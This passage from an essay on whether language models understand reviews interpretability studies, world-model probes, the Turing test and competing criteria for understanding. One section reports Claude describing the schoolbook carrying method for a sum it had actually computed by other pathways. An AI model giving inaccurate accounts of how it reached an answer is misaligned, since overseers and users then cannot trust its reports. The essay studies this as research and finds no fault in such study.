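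The network failed mainly because it lost track of where the taxi was. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the current intersection becomes weak, and the pattern for another can outweigh it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not where the taxi is. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride, with at least 20 moves still to go, made up 0.1 per cent of all positions in familiar rides but 5.4 per cent in one of the harder tests.

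When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the network's success rate on their detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This supports their diagnosis, though the edit fixed only some of the failures.

The network trained on shortest routes had a different problem, because it represented the rough direction of the destination but had no adequate map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections from its activity, and it completed none of the rides in their detour test. The simpler probe that Vafa and colleagues used had found the current intersection 91 per cent of the time in their shortest-route network, so one probe can have a high average score even when the network's map is poor.

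Both networks went wrong on detours, but only one clearly lacked a map. Someone who saw only their wrong turns could easily have drawn the same conclusion about both. The difference in training also helps explain the results, because a network trained only on the shortest routes has had no training in recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference between two versions of Othello-GPT. When they forced unexpected moves, the version trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

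### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might represent its subject well enough for the task it was trained on but not for a new one. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation in the planets' positions.

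Newton explained such orbits by the force between the sun and a planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this relation, it should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

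They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their network behaves as if it has many separate rules of thumb instead of one law. For unfamiliar questions, this means that near-perfect predictions about where planets go are no guarantee of even rough answers about what pulls them.

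They found a similar limit in Othello. When they trained networks further to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true one. The networks had apparently learned enough about the board for their original task, but not enough to answer every question about it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues represented positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and making each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones, and it learned only a rough map of space. Without accurate distances, it could hardly work out a force that depends on them.

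Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and added small errors to the training data so that the networks learned to recover from mistakes. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes could read the force better than the ellipse, with an R² for force of about 0.999. What the first network learned resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while what the second learned resembles Newton's explanation of them by force.

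So networks of this general type can represent the force, which weakens any broad conclusion from the earlier failure. But the Kepler-like network predicted orbits more accurately, because it fitted a curve to many points and was therefore less sensitive to small errors. Someone choosing by predictive accuracy would have picked it over the network that had Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training. Their evidence that it represents the force comes from probes, which can't show by themselves that a network uses the force to make its predictions.

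### Following a single answer

A language model deals with far more than one map or game, so researchers often can't say in advance what its world model should contain. They can instead trace how it produced one answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Lindsey and colleagues did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using a diagram called an attribution graph.

Single units in a network are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the first one's computation with different units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called features, tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as a disease or a place. Researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and draw the contributions as lines in a graph. The full graph has millions of lines,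 so they keep only those that account for most of the computation. The result is an approximation, with error terms that nobody can interpret for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude's first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention.

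Important lines ran from the symptoms in the prompt to features for preeclampsia, and from there to its other symptoms. If Claude had reached its answers because the words often appear together in medical texts, the lines should have run directly from the symptoms in the prompt to "visual disturbances". Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis.

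MYCIN lacked this kind of connection between cholera and its symptoms. A model that reasons through the disease is more likely to diagnose an unusual set of symptoms correctly than one that relies on which words appear together. But the graph describes one answer to one prompt, so it doesn't show that Claude would reason the same way about a rarer disease, or even about the same disease described in different words.

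Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One pathway used stored associations with similar sums to estimate that the answer was around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

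Claude explained a correct way to add, but not the one it had just used. It could presumably have learned the explanation from schoolbooks and the calculation from practice with sums, without connecting the two. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and a bad one wouldn't show that the calculation was poor.

### One mechanism for several questions

Mechanisms for arithmetic vary in how general they are. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that Llama 3, a language model from Meta, does sums with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each apply to certain numbers. For example, one unit in an early layer responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers ending in 8. Some of these rules apply only within a limited range, so a model that depends on them might do well on one set of sums and badly on another.

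*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by Feucht and colleagues, found a more general mechanism in the related model Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the same 28 units, 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February. Queloz and Beckmann explain that researchers had instead expected it to count around a circle of twelve months, where January follows December.

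The adding mechanism uses circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. One circle can be ambiguous. On the circle with five positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle with 20 positions puts them in different places. The model can identify the sum by combining several circles.

Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 units by changing their activity. On one wording of a question asking what time it will be in a given number of hours, the unmodified model was right 86.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 78.8 per cent when they switched off all the units of that type in the layer except the 28, to 48.4 per cent when they switched off only the 28, and to 16.7 per cent when they reversed the signs of the 28. The 28 units matter a great deal, but the model can often get the answer without them.

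On a differently worded question, about the time of a flight, even the unmodified model was right only 39.5 per cent of the time. So a model can have a general way of adding hours and still do badly when the wording changes. It might also fail on a clock with ten hours. The addition would stay the same, but the model would have to convert the sum differently, and might convert it as if the clock had twelve hours.

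### Good and bad mechanisms in the same model

A model can apply several mechanisms to the same question, and the best one doesn't always determine the answer. In the small arithmetic networks that Millière and Rathkopf describe, memorised answers kept causing errors after the networks had developed a general method. These errors stopped only when further training removed the memorised answers.

Queloz and Beckmann report similar conflicts in language models. In one case, a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises. One mechanism correctly tracked the logical form, but others responded to whether the statements were plausible. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than a valid one about apples being fruit. In a study of bracket matching, researchers raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per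 cent by strengthening its reliable mechanisms.

Before that change, anyone testing the model on brackets would have seen it fail almost every time and might reasonably have concluded that it didn't understand them. Repeating the test would not have corrected the mistake, because the same unreliable mechanisms would have determined the answer each time. Interference doesn't explain every failure, however. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had no good map, and strengthening its signals would not have created one. To attribute a failure to interference, a researcher has to find the better mechanism and show that it can produce right answers.

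Evidence from inside a model can mislead in similar ways. Someone who found only the pathway that estimates 36 + 59 as about 92 might conclude that Claude was guessing, but this estimate was part of a method that gave exactly 95. Switching off a mechanism can also have little effect because others take over. When researchers suppressed a part of GPT-2 that helped it supply the right name in a sentence about John and Mary, backup parts in later layers compensated. Someone who saw only the unchanged answer might wrongly conclude that the suppressed part had done nothing.

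Success is no more reliable than failure as a guide to whether a system understands. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that researchers trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did this reliably, but partly by using actors' names, since some had appeared mostly in good reviews and others mostly in bad ones. When the researchers replaced an actor's name with one that had the opposite association, the classification often changed, even though the review expressed the same opinion of the film.

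## When to attribute understanding

An observer can mistakenly attribute understanding to a system that lacks it, such as the film-review classifier that relied on actors' names, or deny it to a system that has it, such as the model whose reliable mechanism for matching brackets was overridden by less reliable ones. Every criterion for attributing understanding risks both mistakes, but the relative risk of each varies by criterion.

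### Conversation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. At first, the players are a man and a woman who answer typed questions, and the man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

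Turing compared the imitation game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an interrogator questions a witness whose sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Because each question depends on the previous answer, a student who has only memorised a few facts about the poem will soon get stuck.

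People can also play the game without examining anyone's understanding. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study of nearly 500 people. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular human character, but only 36 per cent without that instruction. They chose ELIZA 23 per cent of the time.

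The instruction doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it could hardly have doubled the model's understanding. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. Turing had expected a machine playing the game to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

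Conversation is good evidence of understanding when the interrogator asks searching questions about a subject, but much weaker evidence when she only has to guess who is human. Defining understanding as success in conversation would wrongly credit Block's lookup machine, and could wrongly exclude a machine that thinks very differently from people. Turing called the second objection "a very strong one", but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well.

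### Success that survives changes

A tester who doesn't care whether a system seems human can change the wording, rules or facts of a question and see whether the answers remain correct. The film-review classifier would fail this test as soon as someone swapped the actors' names. In *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, van Dijk (2025) suggests that testers also paraphrase each question, ask it several times with a little randomness in the model's choice of words, and record how confident the model is. A model with 51 per cent confidence in a wrong answer is nearly undecided, but simply marking the answer wrong would hide this.

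This criterion wrongly excludes systems whose good mechanisms are overridden by bad ones. It still includes the lookup machine, because Block's team has already written a sensible reply to every variation. In practice, the bigger problem is that a tester can try only some of the variations and has to guess about the rest.

People also disagree about which successes matter. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) proposes baseline requirements for understanding. A system fails them if it acts successfully but invents the reasons why its actions work, or if it diagnoses a problem correctly but can't act effectively on the diagnosis. These requirements suit medicine well but practical skills less well, since a cricketer can catch nearly every ball and still explain very badly how she does it.

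### The right internal structure

The lookup machine does badly if understanding requires a system's internal structure to match the subject. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) shows why matching outputs may not be enough. Centaur is a language model trained further on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues found that, on one of the tasks, models without this training could sometimes predict people's choices about as well when given a description of the task. They call inferring from humanlike results that a system works as people do the "ascription fallacy".

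A system that works differently from people might still understand. Its understanding of a disease depends on whether its internal structure fits the disease, not on whether that structure resembles a doctor's brain.

A world model that fits its subject may not be enough for understanding either. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses case studies from the philosophy of science to question whether a world model amounts to human-level understanding. A student might, for example, follow every line of a proof and keep track of what each line establishes, but not see why the proof works. She would wrongly count as understanding the proof under a criterion that required only a record of each step. Researchers can also miss a structure that is there, as they did when the first linear probes failed to recover the board state from Othello-GPT's activations.

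### Attribution by default

Grzankowski and colleagues start by noting that many users say a chatbot knows or wants something, much as they would of a person. They quote Harnad, who remarked in 1992 that we would never need to see a lifelong pen pal to infer that they had a mind. He argued that it would therefore be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote the same letters just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues propose attributing a mind to such a system by default, though evidence can defeat the attribution. For example, someone taken in by ELIZA should stop attributing a mind to it after learning how it works.

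Grzankowski and colleagues apply their view, modest inflationism, to mental states that don't require much. On one account, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right effects on reasoning and action, and a language model might have such states. They are more cautious about consciousness, which may need a much more integrated mind. They admit that this account of belief may leave out something important about people, such as emotion or self-awareness, but argue that a system that fits it would still have a real mental state, though a simpler one than ours.

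They name knowledge, belief and desire as undemanding states. The default seems to cover understanding too if understanding is an ability or an internal model, but it doesn't if understanding requires experience.

Attributing understanding by default will tend to credit models with too much, because most users never look for evidence that a model doesn't understand. A company can also make its chatbot seem more like a person by changing a prompt. Van Dijk argues that we attribute understanding to one another because it helps us predict what people will do. By that standard, a user who thinks a model understands rhyme but keeps predicting its rhymes wrongly has a reason to withdraw or narrow the attribution.

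### The case for not attributing it at all

Deflationists hold that people shouldn't apply mental terms like "understand" to language models. As Van Dijk reports, Murray Shanahan argues that someone who types "The capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking the model which word is most likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text. "Amsterdam" is the right answer to that question too, so it doesn't show that the model knows anything about the Netherlands. Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that a model produces text without communicative intent because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

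The deflationist position is most persuasive when it combines these points with Bender's remark that people perceive meaning in any words they can read. Their impression of a mind is then poor evidence that there is one. If training on text also explains a model's fluency, there seems to be no need to mention understanding. Deflationists can add that the word "understanding" misleads people in practice, because they expect a model with one ability to have the others that accompany it in people, and models often lack them.

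Grzankowski and colleagues object that predicting the next token includes many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, so a model that predicts tokens may also be doing arithmetic. They also point out that "it predicts the next token" would explain any output, right or wrong, so nobody can use it to work out which questions a model will fail. By contrast, if a model can reason about false beliefs, it should do well on new stories, which a tester can check.

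This is a good answer to the claim that token prediction leaves no room for understanding. It is a weaker answer to the warning about misleading expectations, which the evidence on uneven abilities largely supports. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that training probably explains away a model's reports of conscious experience. Such reports are weak evidence that the model has any, because its training text is full of people's descriptions of their own experiences.

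*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes to models a functional kind of understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not the embodied, experiential kind that people have.

### Why a doctor has to ask

Queloz and Beckmann think that people who use these systems can't avoid the question. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its surprising diagnosis. Even if she accepts the deflationist's advice and thinks of the model only as matching patterns, she still needs to know which kind of pattern produced the diagnosis. Some patterns reflect what causes what in a disease, while others reflect only which words appear together.

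A doctor can't decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a patient just from its score of 95 per cent on a test of medical diagnosis, because a model can get such a score partly by using shortcuts. The model's record with similar patients would be more useful, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this patient has, which the doctor doesn't yet know.

The doctor therefore has to ask about the process behind the answer: whether the diagnosis would change if the cause were different, whether it would stay the same if an irrelevant detail changed, and whether it fits what the model says about the course of the disease and its treatment. Philosophers use much the same questions to define understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor is again using the concept of understanding without calling it that.

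The argument shows that the question has practical consequences, but it gives less support for using the word "understanding". A doctor may also want to know how a blood analyser works before she trusts an unusual reading, but she isn't asking what the analyser understands. A deflationist could say that in both cases she is asking about reliability. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that a deflationist who draws all the same distinctions and uses them to decide whom to trust has effectively conceded the debate.

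### Sound circuitry in control

Queloz and Beckmann also think the ordinary concept of understanding needs to change before it will suit language models. They say it assumes that a person's abilities to explain something, do it, predict it and find mistakes in it all come from a single source. This isn't strictly true even of people, who often discover how little they understand a familiar device when they try to explain it. But people can use pen and paper, and one another's questions, to connect what they know, so their abilities usually match fairly well.

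A language model may have several mechanisms for the same ability. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task without the rest of the network, penalising the reuse of connections already found. They found several sets with little overlap, and no connection was indispensable. So if a mechanism that researchers know to be good is inactive, the model may still be answering by another good method.

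Their proposal is that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry" for the task. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states correspond, and not by accident, to the parts of the subject that matter and to how those parts depend on one another. Its steps must also use this correspondence in a way that would reliably give correct answers if nothing interfered. There are four conditions:

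1. The model contains sound circuitry for the task.
2. The case at hand activates it.
3. The model applies it correctly to the case, unlike the taxi network that had a good map but lost track of the taxi's position on it.
4. The circuitry controls what the model says or does, and worse mechanisms don't outweigh it.

The circuitry can consist of several mechanisms that would be inadequate alone, like the two that Claude combined to add 36 and 59. Different circuitry may also produce the answers on different occasions. A model understands a whole subject, for a certain task and range of cases, to the extent that its answers come from sound circuitry throughout that range. Such understanding gives users some reason to trust the model's answers within the range, though other evidence can outweigh it.

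Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's circuitry is, and hold is how reliably that circuitry determines the answer. A model with a few narrow rules that always operate has a shallower understanding but a firmer hold than the taxi network with the good map. Both will get some questions right and others wrong, so a tester who sees only the answers may be unable to tell them apart.

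The difference affects what developers should do. A model without sound circuitry needs more basic training, while one that has it but uses it unreliably may need only some further training or more room to reason. Queloz and Beckmann report an experiment that supports this. Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model, and found that the base model already had the mechanisms for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. They then trained a simple program to choose the next move and push the base model's activity towards that move. This closed most of the gap between the two models.

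The proposal's most obvious drawback is that someone has to look inside the model. The doctor can't do this, and researchers can't fully reverse-engineer the largest models either. Queloz and Beckmann reply that partial evidence is still useful. They suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases, checking that the models respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones, and reading the evidence about internal mechanisms that developers increasingly publish. In practice, then, the doctor would mostly rely on whether the model keeps succeeding when the cases change, and Queloz and Beckmann's criterion would explain why that success matters.

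Queloz and Beckmann's concept of understanding may also differ from what people mean by the word. A pocket calculator has states that correspond to numbers and steps that use them correctly, so by the same standard it seems to understand addition. They could reply that its understanding is extremely narrow, or that their definition covers only systems like language models. But someone who asks whether a machine understands may want to know whether anything makes sense to it, and learning that its answers are trustworthy won't settle that question. Queloz and Beckmann are open about redesigning the concept to guide trust, and their version seems better for that purpose than the old one.

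### Requiring consciousness or a history

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to be sure would be to be that person. He said people avoid arguing about this endlessly by following a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. His reply works against someone who demands certainty. But a person could hold that understanding requires feeling, and reasonably infer that other people feel because they have similar brains and bodies, without extending that inference to a computer.

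Chen and colleagues give an example that makes the requirement more attractive. Someone can know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give them a deeper understanding of the difference. Similarly, understanding a friend's grief may require some sense of what grief feels like. Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to accept such examples without making experience part of understanding. Falling in love may be the only way to form a good internal model of love, but understanding love is just having that model. If so, a machine that acquired the same model without the experience would understand love too.

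The case for considering history is strongest when history affects what a test result means. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. A graduate's high score is good evidence that she can handle real cases, partly because of the experience and abilities that usually come with it. A model with the same score lacks that experience and may lack the abilities. This is a reason to test the model further, but not to deny that it understands law if it then handles new cases well.

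On a stricter view, having the right history is part of what understanding is. Its defenders can explain why a state is about Alex and not about Alex B., whom the AI therapist has never met. But they have to accept that one of two identical systems might understand while the other doesn't. That distinction wouldn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis.

### Stating the claim precisely

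Many disputes about understanding come from vague claims. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) argues that a claim about a capacity should specify which system has it, when, for which tasks, from what inputs and with what resources. The paper imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of searching it. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes the mapmaker never considered. Both then receive reports on all 15 possible connections in a different network. One system stores a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No question about the first map, however difficult, would have revealed this difference.

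Both systems understand the first map in a useful sense, but only one can learn a new map from such reports. Wu makes a similar point about Othello-GPT. Evidence that the model uses a representation of the board supports claims about what it can do in Othello, but doesn't show that it could work out the structure of an unfamiliar game.

A precise claim might be that in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could distinguish real requirements from absent ones in short questions about everyday errands nearly as well as human raters. Anyone can check that, unlike the claim that AI has common sense. It also allows for degrees, since the model could do this somewhat better or in more kinds of situation. Chen and colleagues describe another way understanding can be deeper. Someone who understands planetary motion through Newton's laws understands it more deeply than someone who has only Kepler's, because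 Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

### Six cases

The table applies the four criteria to six cases, using Queloz and Beckmann's version of the requirement about internal structure. The last case is a hypothetical model that combines the records of different systems from 2026.

| Case | Unrestricted conversation | Success that survives changes | Sound circuitry in control | Attribution by default |
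|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup machine | Yes | Yes | No | No, once we know how it works |
| Searle's room | Yes | Yes | Depends on the program | Yes, unless the program counts against it |
| SAM, the restaurant program | No | No | Slightly, for simple restaurant stories | No |
| Blind adult speaking of colour | Yes | Mostly | Probably | Yes |
| Octopus | No, once the bear appears | No | Unknown | At first, then disputed |
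| Model that proves theorems but errs on the car wash | Probably | Yes for proofs, no for some errands | Unknown | Yes for mathematics, less so for errands |

The lookup machine and Searle's room never give a bad answer, so failure can't explain why the verdicts on them differ. The verdict on the lookup machine depends on whether its internal workings matter to understanding. The verdict on the room also depends on whether "the system" means the man or everything in the room, and on what the rule book contains. If the book is a table of replies, the room is another lookup machine. But the whole room might meet Queloz and Beckmann's conditions if the book contains the weights of a well-trained network, though the man would still understand no Chinese.

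The criteria give nearly the same result for SAM. Its inability to say why John ordered a hamburger is evidence that it lacks understanding, but anyone who read its script could have reached the same conclusion without asking it a question.

The blind adult gets some facts about colour wrong, such as which things are yellow, and still does well on all four criteria. Someone who thinks understanding "yellow" requires visual experience would say that she doesn't fully understand the word, even if she knew the colour of everything. Her mistakes therefore make no difference to the disagreement over whether visual experience is required.

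The octopus fails because Bender and Koller wrote the story that way. If the octopus instead gave A excellent advice about the bear, the first two verdicts would change to "yes", the third would depend on how he worked out the advice, and Bender and Koller's own verdict could stay the same.

Failure matters most in the last case, where it separates what the model understands from what it may not understand. But the car wash question alone would hardly expose the model in conversation, since more than a quarter of people also said to walk. A deflationist would answer "no" for the whole row, including the proofs. Among those who accept that a model can understand something, the remaining disagreement is about why it told the user to walk. If the model has no representation of where the car must be, it doesn't understand that part of the errand. If it has one but gives more weight to the short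 distance, its understanding has a weak hold, in Queloz and Beckmann's terms.
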